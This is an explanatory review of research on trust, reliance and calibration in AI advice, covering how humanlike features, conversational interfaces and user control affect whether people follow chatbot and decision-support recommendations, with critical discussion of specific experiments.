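# Human-likeness, conversation and user control as sources of trust in AI advice

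## What do trust, reliance, human-likeness and control mean, and how are they measured?

An AI adviser is a computer system that gives a person an answer, an estimate or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include chatbots that answer health questions, recommender systems that suggest films, and programs that estimate whether a mole is malignant. How far people follow such advice depends only partly on its accuracy. Researchers have studied three other influences: humanlike features, such as a name, a voice or a friendly tone; a conversational interface, in which the user and the system exchange messages or speech; and the user's ability to adjust or steer the system. This research comes from engineering, psychology, economics and medicine, and researchers in these fields do not always mean the same thing by "trust".

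### Trust and reliance

Most researchers who study trust in AI use a definition from *Trust in automation* (2004), which Lee and See wrote with autopilots and factory controllers in mind. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as adopting an answer, moving an estimate towards the advice or leaving the autopilot on.

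Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape attitudes towards it, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can come between them. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, and a person may rely on a system they do not much trust because the alternative is worse. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) credited teaching assistants and instructors with more expertise than AI, yet turned to the AI more because social barriers kept them from asking a person. Such interviews establish that trust and reliance can diverge, but not how often they do.

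Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See gave examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

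People can trust a system for different reasons. Lee and See sorted these into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), which correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence in a person. Many researchers use a simpler division between cognitive trust, which rests on judged competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on feelings of care or closeness. A kind tone could plausibly raise affective trust while giving the user no information about accuracy.

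### When trust fits the system

More trust is better only if it is warranted. Lee and See used "calibration" for the overall match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and later researchers have measured the mismatch as a calibration gap or calibration error. Trust can match capability overall but still be too high or too low for particular tasks. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of geography questions and 65% of tax questions correctly, and a user asks equal numbers of each. A user who expects it to be right 80% of the time on either topic is perfectly calibrated on average, but trusts it too little on geography and too much on tax. This user's trust lacks functional specificity, meaning that it doesn't differ between the functions of the system. Temporal specificity means that trust rises and falls with the system's capability from one moment or situation to the next.

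Lee and See also described resolution, which is how much trust changes when reliability changes. If a system's accuracy drops from 95% to 60% and a user's trust falls only from 85% to 80%, resolution is poor, because a large drop in accuracy has produced only a small drop in trust. Trust calibration in the broad sense includes all of this, both the overall match between trust and reliability and the match from case to case.

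### Human-likeness and anthropomorphism

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human-likeness, which concerns how designers present a system, from anthropomorphism, which concerns how people interpret it. A chatbot with a first name, a cartoon face and a habit of writing "I" has humanlike features even if no user takes it for a mind. Users anthropomorphise it when they attribute human traits or mental states to it. An experimenter can add a name and an emoji to a chatbot, but has to ask users whether they now see it as more human. In the causal account in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), the system's behaviour affects how users perceive it, and those perceptions affect what users do, though the behaviour may not change their perceptions and a change in perceptions may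 not change what they do.

Seeing a chatbot as human can also mean several things. Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The right kind of human-like*, used the responses of 373 people to divide perceptions of text-based agents into appearance, capacity and personality. Appearance covers a general impression of humanness and more specific humanlike features. Capacity covers judgments about whether the agent can feel and desire, communicate, choose, and think. Personality covers competence (apparent ability), warmth (a friendly, caring manner) and morality. A chatbot may seem very competent but not very warm, or the reverse. Two users may therefore give a chatbot the same score for humanness when one is thinking of its fluency and the other of its kindness. Ischen and colleagues recommend combining a direct question about humanness with indirect items about these more specific perceptions.

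### Control and the feeling of control

Outcome control is the ability to change or override what a system produces, for example by correcting a sales forecast or removing a film from a list of recommendations. Process control is the ability to choose how the system produces its output, for example by selecting the inputs or the algorithm.

A user's feeling of control may not match either kind of actual control. A slider that isn't connected to the output could make someone feel in charge, while a powerful setting three menus down gives real control that few people will notice. Researchers can measure how much control a system offers by inspecting it or by changing its settings and observing the output, but they have to ask users how much control they feel.

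### Asking people, and playing for money

An estimated 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with a questionnaire, according to a figure cited in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024). The most common questionnaire dates from 2000 and has twelve statements for the user to rate, seven about trust and five about distrust. Its designers treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all twelve into one score. Scharowski and colleagues tested this practice on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then rated the systems. The ratings fitted two separate scales, one for trust and one for distrust, better than a single scale. If the two are separate, a user can be both hopeful and wary about the same chatbot, but the single average would give that user the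 same score as someone with no strong feelings.

The heavy use of self-report is a particular problem for research on humanlike design. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews studies of the uncanny valley, the unease that almost-human figures can cause. Researchers measured trust or related intentions by self-report alone in 46 of those studies and measured behaviour in seven. Participants interacted with an agent in real time in only two of those seven.

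One behavioural measure of trust is the trust game, which comes from economics. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) adapted it for a chatbot in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. The participant starts with 100 points, convertible into money, and can send any number of them to the AI. The number sent is the measure of trust. The AI receives three times that number and can return any part of what it receives. Someone who sends 50 points finishes with 125 if the AI returns 75, and with 50 if it returns nothing.

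A careless choice in the game costs participants real money, unlike a careless answer on a questionnaire. But the game involves no advice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants that the AI aimed to maximise its own points, so players had to guess how generous it would be. A person could expect a chatbot to keep every point and still follow its advice on another subject. The researchers also asked participants directly how much they trusted the AI and whether they trusted its information to be correct, which comes closer to measuring trust in an adviser.

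### Weight of advice

When advice is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves people. The participant makes an estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The usual measure is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If someone first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55, they have moved 15 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The value is negative if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. Researchers often trim both kinds of value. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

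When a person has one adviser who is about as good as they are, it is usually sensible to average the two opinions, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People tend to give it less. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the adviser suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Age, gender and culture made no difference. The description, which can be wrong, was the only unique predictor the researchers found.

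*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an older warning that an average of 0.3 on this measure may come from a mixture of strategies. People might move three tenths of the way toward the advice every time, or ignore most advice and occasionally adopt it completely. The weight also doesn't show whether people moved the right amount. In the example above, 0.75 is too little if the true value is 60 and too much if it is 40.

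Experimenters can use weight of advice to compare advisers by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them all an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164). Some participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Logg and colleagues called this preference algorithm appreciation.

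The better-known term is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the human alternative. Researchers reported it in 2015 among people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. This does not flatly contradict algorithm appreciation, because participants in the photograph task had not seen the algorithm fail. In later experiments by Logg and colleagues, appreciation also weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Even the weight of 0.45 that participants gave the advice in the photograph task was low, since the advice was off by one pound.

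### Right advice and wrong advice

Many advisers give a verdict rather than a number. Researchers then need to measure both how often people accept the advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Suppose an adviser is right on 80 of 100 items. User A accepts 90% of the advice whether it is right or wrong. User B accepts 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Assume that anyone who rejects wrong advice answers correctly, and anyone who rejects right advice answers incorrectly.

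| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by accepting right advice | 72 | 72 |
| Correct by rejecting wrong advice | 2 | 14 |
| Total score | 74 | 86 |
| Share of all advice accepted | 90% | 78% |

User A follows the adviser nearly all the time but scores below 80, which is what the adviser would score alone. User B relies on the adviser less and scores above 80. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the scores of the AI alone and the person alone as baselines, and adds a benchmark for the best possible combination of the two. However, the assumption about rejected advice is generous. If user B finds the correct answer in only half the cases where B rejects wrong advice, B's score falls to 79.

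*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. In 20 of them, participants answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The first answer lets researchers tell whether a person who ends up agreeing with wrong advice was swayed by it or was already wrong. It also lets them calculate relative AI reliance, the share of cases in which a person who started wrong switches to correct advice, and relative self-reliance, the share in which a person who started right rejects wrong advice.

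All of these counts depend on there being a correct answer, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out may not exist for personal and moral advice. The counts also suit systems that output a single label, which most of the earlier studies in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used. A chatbot may reply with several paragraphs, and the user may believe only some of them.

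### An experiment with dermatologists

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, applied most of these measures to the same people. They recruited 223 dermatologists, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Each doctor rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told the doctors that the AI was about 80% accurate and made it misclassify five of the 24 images. The 5,352 cases divided as follows.

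| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |

Underreliance was a larger problem than overreliance. Doctors who started wrong switched to right advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10%. When doctors started right and the AI was wrong, they stayed right in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. Final answers alone would exaggerate overreliance. The doctors ended up wrong in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice (56%), but in 543 of those 625 they had been wrong before they saw it. Advice raised their accuracy only from 64% to 65%, while the AI alone was right 79% of the time.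 The scoring may explain some of the underreliance, since ratings near the middle of the slider counted as wrong. A doctor who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion had shifted a long way towards the advice but was still marked wrong.

The doctors also rated their trust in the AI on a five-item questionnaire. Those ratings explained 5.8% of the variance in weight of advice. Doctors who reported more trust were more likely to adopt correct advice and less likely to resist wrong advice. (The article reports that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variance in these two outcomes, but the accompanying test statistics imply about 6% and 4%.) The researchers measured trust but did not vary it, so these are correlations. Still, they are a reason for caution about any study that finds a design feature raises trust ratings but doesn't check how people used the advice.

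Doctors who were generally inclined to trust technology reported more trust in this system, and that trust made them easier to mislead. Lee and See had cited an older result that suggests the opposite. People who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. The dermatologists learned which advice had been wrong only after the last image, so the trusting ones may have had little chance to adjust.

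Küper and colleagues also asked about control beliefs, meaning a person's lasting sense of mastery over technology in general. One item was about persisting with technical problems despite resistance. These beliefs had no significant effect on trust or reliance. However, the experiment did not test the effect of control over the AI adviser itself, because every doctor had the same freedom to keep or change an answer, and none could alter how the AI reached its rating.

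## Why do people respond to a chatbot as if it were a person?

People can thank a machine, scold it or hold back from criticising it, as they would a person, even when they know it is a machine. Some psychologists attribute this to habit, others to needs that vary from person to person, and others to rules of thumb that an interface triggers. These explanations lead to different predictions about who will respond this way, whether the response fades with experience, and whether a humanlike adviser gains or loses trust.

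### Social habits

In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that "computers are social actors", meaning that people treat computers by the same rules they apply to one another. They tested this by repeating earlier experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people.

One such rule concerns politeness. Reeves and Nass (1996) imagined phoning readers of their own book to ask what they thought of it. Most readers would politely say that it was fine, but they might be less positive if someone else called. Nass and colleagues asked whether people would be polite to a computer in the same way. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure in detail.

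Each student read 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer and rated how much they already knew about each. The experimenter had said that the computer would choose facts to suit the student's knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20. The student then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The computer always reported that eight answers were correct, and it displayed praise for its own teaching. The student then rated the session on 21 items, using adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Some students did this on the computer that had taught them, and others on an identical computer in another room.

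The researchers had removed almost everything humanlike. The computer had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I". Students who rated the computer on the same machine that had taught them still gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who rated it on a different machine gave it 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

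Reeves and Nass explained such results by evolution. For most of human history only living creatures, mainly other people, behaved socially, so people evolved to react quickly to social behaviour without first checking where it comes from. Nass and Moon argued in 2000 that anthropomorphism could not explain the findings. In their view, people can be polite to a computer out of habit while sincerely denying that it has feelings. If they are right, the response should appear in nearly everyone, expert or not, and should not wear off.

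That last prediction failed when Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people in 2022. Both groups gave the computer an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Participants may instead have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared data over the internet. The original comparison also involved only 20 students, so chance could have exaggerated the difference it found.

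Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people worked harder to manage the impression they made when they thought their interviewer was human than when they thought it was a computer. In *One size fits all?*, a study of robots, participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards other humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. These results are evidence against the idea that people treat machines just like people, but they are consistent with a weaker social response. Some researchers have revised the theory accordingly. According to a summary in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, they expect frequent users to develop separate habits for dealing with machines, which gradually replace the habits they learned with people.

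None of this settles how people treat chatbots, which show far stronger social cues than the computer used in the 1994 experiment. A modern version of the experiment would have a chatbot ask users to rate its advice, and compare their answers with ratings given on a separate form.

### Knowledge, prediction and company

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo gave anthropomorphism itself a central place. In *On seeing human* (2007), they set out to explain why people attribute minds to some things and not others, and why some people do it more. They proposed three factors:

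- **Available knowledge.** People know more about people than about almost anything else, so they draw on that knowledge when something is unfamiliar or looks or moves like a human.
- **The wish to predict.** People want to understand and control what is around them, and treating a thing as if it had intentions is a ready way to make sense of it.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack human contact may look for it elsewhere.

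The theory therefore predicts large differences between people and situations. An erratic chatbot should seem more human than a dependable one, and a chatbot should seem more human to a lonely user than to a user with plenty of friends.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the second factor. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (correlation 0.52). In a second group of 63, malfunctions also correlated with saying that the computer seemed to have "beliefs and desires" (0.34). Frustrated owners might simply talk this way, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 32 people descriptions of 30 gadgets, half of them predictable. One gadget was an alarm clock that reacts when its owner presses snooze. In the predictable version, the owner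 could program it either to run away or to jump on top of them. In the unpredictable version, it might do either.

Participants were asked to rate how far each gadget literally seemed to have a mind, intentions, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. Unpredictability raised the ratings, but both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so on the whole people did not think that a gadget such as an alarm clock had a mind.

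In their final experiment, Waytz and colleagues found that anthropomorphising something made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. A user who thinks of a chatbot as trying to help may therefore feel that they understand why it gave its advice, whether or not they do.

Evidence is mixed on whether lonely people are more likely to attribute human traits to objects and machines. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* confirmed this tendency toward objects such as gadgets among 178 people, and found that thinking about a close, supportive relationship weakened it. However, *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others saw robots as more human. The effect of loneliness may vary across cultures, or robots may meet a different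 need from gadgets such as alarm clocks.

### Rules of thumb about machines

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar asked instead how people decide what to believe online when they cannot check it all. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) proposed that features of an interface act as cues, each of which can trigger a rule of thumb about quality. A shopper who sees an invitation to chat with a customer-service agent may think "good service" and conclude that the site's information is good too. This happens only if the shopper notices the cue, has the rule readily in mind and finds it relevant to the decision.

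One of these rules is the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine is objective and free of ideological bias. In an earlier experiment, Sundar and Nass showed people identical online news stories but varied who had supposedly chosen them. People rated the stories as higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. (They liked the stories best when they thought other users had chosen them, which Sundar attributes to a bandwagon rule.)

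On this account, a face or a chatty manner makes a system seem less like a machine, which may weaken users' assumption that it is objective. The same features can also make users feel they are dealing with a social being, which Sundar expected to help with emotional content. Users might therefore trust a chatbot more for being humanlike when it comforts them, but less when it selects their news. Neither the theory of social habits nor the three-factor theory leads directly to this prediction.

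People hold both positive and negative beliefs about machines. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* distinguishes a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, the belief that they cannot make nuanced subjective judgments. In surveys of 1,129 participants in total, *Machine heuristic* (2024) found six groups of labels that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

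Because the positive rule predicts trust in an AI and the negative rule predicts distrust, together they can explain almost any result afterwards. Researchers can test the account if they also measure which beliefs people hold. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *When an AI Says It Is False* with 291 American adults, who saw fact-checks from either a human or an AI. Users' trust depended on how strongly the interface brought the positive beliefs to mind. But the researchers varied the fact-checker and not the beliefs, so some people may have believed the system was accurate because they trusted it for other reasons.

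Sundar later added a second route to trust. Penn State's *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence* describes a "cue route", based on how a system looks or what it appears to do, and an "action route", based on how it works with the user. The action route seems especially relevant to chatbots, since most of what a user sees of a chatbot is the conversation.

### What users notice

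Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked users what gave them the impression of talking to a human. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,100 people, 200 in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries. Each person chatted in their own language with GPT-4o, then a current OpenAI model, for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human.

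Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on ten five-point scales. About 68% placed it on the humanlike side and 25% on the machinelike side. They also answered open questions about what made them feel they were, or were not, talking to a human. These answers differed greatly from the ratings.

| Feature or trait | Share who rated the chatbot as having it | Share who mentioned it in open answers |
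|---|---|---|
| Conversation flow | no rating | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's perspective | no rating | 24.4% |
| Response speed | no rating | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | no rating | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | under 0.5% |

The percentages for the open answers are rough. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers under 38 labels. When two of the researchers sorted 100 answers by hand, their agreement averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences, such as the one between perspective and speed, therefore mean little. The counts also combine favorable and unfavorable mentions, so the 22.5% for response speed includes both people who thought the chatbot replied too fast to be human and people who found its timing natural.

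Still, the general pattern fits the theories that stress behaviour. People mostly wrote about how the conversation went, and hardly anyone mentioned warmth (also under 0.5%). However, this was a short chat about everyday matters, and people might notice warmth more when they are upset.

### Differences between countries

Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human-likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues grouped the countries by these ratings, so some gap between the groups was inevitable. The correlation between a country's rating and its cultural distance from the United States was 0.52, but with only ten countries it was not statistically significant.

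Japan's place in the lower group is surprising because some researchers had expected people there to be more open to humanlike machines, given Japanese traditions that attribute spirit to objects. People in different countries may also differ in how they use rating scales or understand a translated word such as "humanlike".

Ratings also rose with age up to a peak, at roughly 50 based on the published coefficients, and then fell. They did not differ significantly between men and women, or between heavy and light users of AI. The lack of a difference by use is only weak evidence against the idea that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar, because chatbots of this quality were still new to everyone in 2024, and a deliberate rating is not the same as an automatic reaction like politeness.

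### Do three quarters of users think a chatbot is conscious?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the rating scales may have prompted people to think of the chatbot as conscious. Someone who has never wondered whether a chatbot is conscious has to answer when asked in a survey, and "somewhat conscious" may seem reasonable after a fluent conversation. The word "conscious" is also vague, and some people may have meant only that the chatbot seemed aware of what they had written. Waytz and colleagues asked people to rate gadgets literally, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report no such instruction. When they made the chatbot more humanlike in a later six-country experiment, its consciousness ratings did not rise significantly.

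But the open answers don't show that people reject the idea. Participants were asked what made the chatbot seem human or not, and people naturally answer that with things they can observe. Someone explaining how they knew a caller was a real person would mention the pauses and the jokes, and probably wouldn't say "she was conscious". A user could notice the flow of the conversation, conclude that the chatbot has a mind, and write down only what they noticed about the flow. The language model that sorted the answers also listed only the most relevant labels for each person, so it may have left out passing remarks.

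The 75% figure is therefore poor evidence of what users believe, and so is the figure of under 0.5%. A fairer test would be to ask some participants the open questions before showing them any scales, and then ask them directly whether they meant "conscious" literally.

When the researchers asked people whether they would prefer a more or less humanlike system than the one they had just used, 76.2% chose "more" or "much more". If people judge human-likeness mainly by flow, understanding and timing, many of them may have been asking for a chatbot that follows a conversation better rather than one that simulates personality and feeling.

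## Do humanlike features make people trust an AI adviser more?

Early experiments suggested that a face or a voice makes people trust a computer adviser more. In larger recent experiments, humanlike features usually made chatbots seem more human but had little consistent effect on how much people trusted them or followed their advice.

### Early evidence from faces and voices

Many online shops use product recommendation agents, programs that advise customers on what to buy. *Evaluating Anthropomorphic Product Recommendation Agents* (Qiu and Benbasat, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment on agents with a humanlike figure and a human voice. These features increased shoppers' sense of social presence, the feeling that someone else is there. Social presence was associated with more trust in the agent, more enjoyment and a greater willingness to use it as a decision aid. *The Influence of Social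 Presence on Evaluating Personalized Recommender Systems* (Choi, Lee and Kim, 2009) also reports that social presence raised trust and made people more willing to use a recommender system again. The effect on willingness was smaller for practical products than for products people buy for pleasure.

These are effects on beliefs and intentions, so we can't tell from them whether shoppers bought what the agent recommended or whether the recommendation was good.

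*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) tested two features of language models, a voice and the word "I", on 2,165 American adults. Each participant asked a simulated language model 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, but some participants only read them while others also heard them in a synthetic voice. The introduction to each answer was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

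The voice made the system seem more human, and participants who heard it rated the answers as more accurate. The answers were identical, so this extra confidence had no basis. But the voice did not change how risky people thought it was to rely on the information, whether they would check it elsewhere, or how trustworthy they found the system overall.

The word "I" did not make the system seem more human. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but it had the opposite effect on answers about careers. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" may have suggested an expert in the medication answers and a personal opinion in the career answers.

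Trust was strongly correlated with how human participants thought the system was, even though neither of the features the researchers added had raised overall trust. Later experiments have found the same puzzling pattern.

### The six-country experiment

After their ten-country survey, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants again chatted with GPT-4o and knew it was an AI. The researchers varied two sets of features independently, producing four versions of the chatbot.

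| | Less humanlike | More humanlike |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and delivery | Robot emoji; quick, even replies in a neutral tone | Human emoji and a name, such as Alex; replies of varying speed and length in an informal tone |
| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic; asks social follow-up questions and adapts to the user's style |

This setup, called a 2×2 design, lets researchers measure the effect of each set of features alone and check whether the two together have a larger effect than their sum. Compared with the least humanlike version, humanlike appearance and delivery raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.204 points on a five-point scale, and sociability raised them by 0.181. The version with both scored 0.386 points higher, about the sum of the two separate effects. The combined effect is modest, about a third of the standard deviation of the same ratings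 in the ten-country survey.

The humanlike features did not measurably increase trust. In the trust game, players decide how many points to risk on the AI's generosity, and they sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations (d = 0.002). An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, ruled out an effect as large as 0.2, so the null result is not just a sign that the sample was too small. Trust ratings on the questionnaire did not rise significantly either.

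Participants did send more messages to the most humanlike version of the chatbot than to the least humanlike one (d = 0.25). The most humanlike version also wrote more, though nobody had instructed it to, so the participants and the chatbot may have prompted each other to write more.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust did not change because participants did not think the humanlike chatbot was more capable. Ratings of its competence, its intelligence and how far it shared the user's goals did not change significantly. This explanation is plausible, since a friendlier manner gives no new reason to think that a chatbot can help. But the researchers did not vary competence, so they could not test whether trust would rise if the chatbot also seemed more capable.

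### Brazil and Japan

The overall result may hide differences between countries. Humanlike design significantly raised ratings of human-likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. In Brazil, it also made people more willing to use the AI again, more likely to see it as a friend and more likely to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a humanlike appearance and delivery but low sociability reduced all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with humanlike machines and therefore quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

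These comparisons were exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. The researchers looked at six outcomes for three versions in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would appear significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere.

The Japanese result also fits poorly with *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot adoption research. It found that the link between anthropomorphism and trust was stronger in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and weaker in more individualistic countries. One possible reason is that the meta-analysis looked at how human a chatbot seems to its users, while the experiment tested particular features that may have seemed charming in one country and false in another.

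### Casual chat and serious advice

The conversations in the six-country experiment, like those in the earlier survey, were short chats about everyday subjects. Participants had no particular goal, and nothing they cared about depended on the answers. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together has much more at stake, and worry could make them more responsive to a kind voice, or make them ignore the tone and look for signs of expertise.

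The trust game also has limited relevance to serious advice because it measures whether people expect the AI to be generous. The person with the two medicines needs to know whether the AI's advice is correct.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to medical or financial advice, or to emotional support in a crisis. They also tested only text. The accuracy ratings in Cohn and colleagues' experiment suggest that a voice may increase trust more than a name and an emoji do.

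### Investment advice from David and a numbered bot

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested humanlike features in a chatbot that gave financial advice. They asked 1,256 people, over 90% of them American, to consult the chatbot about investing their savings. It had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was called either David or "bot#156", and wrote in either a friendly style with small talk or a distant, procedural one. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations and received a concrete recommendation.

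The writing style had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, adding 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20 points, a borderline result, and the name added 0.01. None of the three features, alone or in combination, significantly changed cognitive or affective trust.

But as in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, people who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more. Perceived human-likeness correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust and 0.59 with affective trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that humanlike features affect trust indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems, and that people differ in how strongly they respond to the same features.

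A rough calculation shows that this is possible, but the effect would be small. The most humanlike version scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on perceived human-likeness than the most machinelike one. If the correlations are entirely causal, the humanlike version should raise cognitive trust by about 0.14 standard deviations (0.35 × 0.39) and affective trust by about 0.21 (0.35 × 0.59). With about 157 people per version, the experiment would miss effects of this size more than half the time.

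The correlations may not be causal, however, because Reani and colleagues could randomly assign only the features, not how participants perceived them. Participants gave all these ratings after the conversation, and someone who liked the recommendation may have rated everything generously, including how human the chatbot seemed.

Participants also rated how risky it would be to follow the recommendation. People with more cognitive trust saw less risk. Affective trust had no such association, and in one analysis people who felt more of it saw slightly more risk. The abstract reports that both kinds of trust reduced perceived risk, but the regression results support this only for cognitive trust. Seeing the chatbot as more human was linked to lower perceived risk through cognitive trust, and this link was stronger among people who said they knew little about finance. Among those who said they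 knew a lot, seeing the chatbot as more human was also directly linked to seeing more risk, and this outweighed the reduction through cognitive trust. Overall, people who found the chatbot more human rated the investment as very slightly riskier.

An older experiment by Kim and McGill, which Reani and colleagues cite, also found that human-likeness can make a risky choice feel either safer or riskier. When gambling machines had human eyes, people who felt powerful saw less risk in them, while people who felt powerless saw more.

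### Competence or care?

Reani and colleagues measured trust and perceived risk but not whether people followed the advice. People might rely more on a humanlike adviser because it seems more capable (cognitive trust) or because it seems to care (affective trust). Researchers have compared these two routes in experiments on public spending, online security, health and investment.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people in the United Kingdom a story about a fictional city planning to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

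The assistant always used the same arguments, but its tone was either neutral or warm, with emojis and praise for the user's questions. The researchers also varied contextualization, meaning whether the assistant explained the arguments through the user's own job, studies or hobbies.

Between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Neither warmth nor personal references had a detectable effect on these decisions or on trust, but they did affect confidence in the experts. The neutral assistant with no personal references reduced that confidence most. Adding only warmth or only personal references made this reduction about seven points smaller on a 100-point scale, while an assistant with both reduced confidence about as much as the neutral one.

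Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that emojis may have seemed unprofessional in a discussion of flood budgets. They did not test either explanation.

Participants who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to follow its argument and reject the budget. Affective trust, which the researchers called emotional trust, did not predict the decision. This favors the cognitive route, but the evidence is weak. The researchers measured trust after the decision, so people who had just followed the assistant may have rated it as competent to justify their choice. The two kinds of trust also shared 60% of their variance, which makes their effects hard to separate. Because the scenario had no correct answer, changing one's mind counts as reliance but not necessarily as overreliance.

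People who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less competent but were more likely to follow its advice, which is a reason not to infer reliance from trust.

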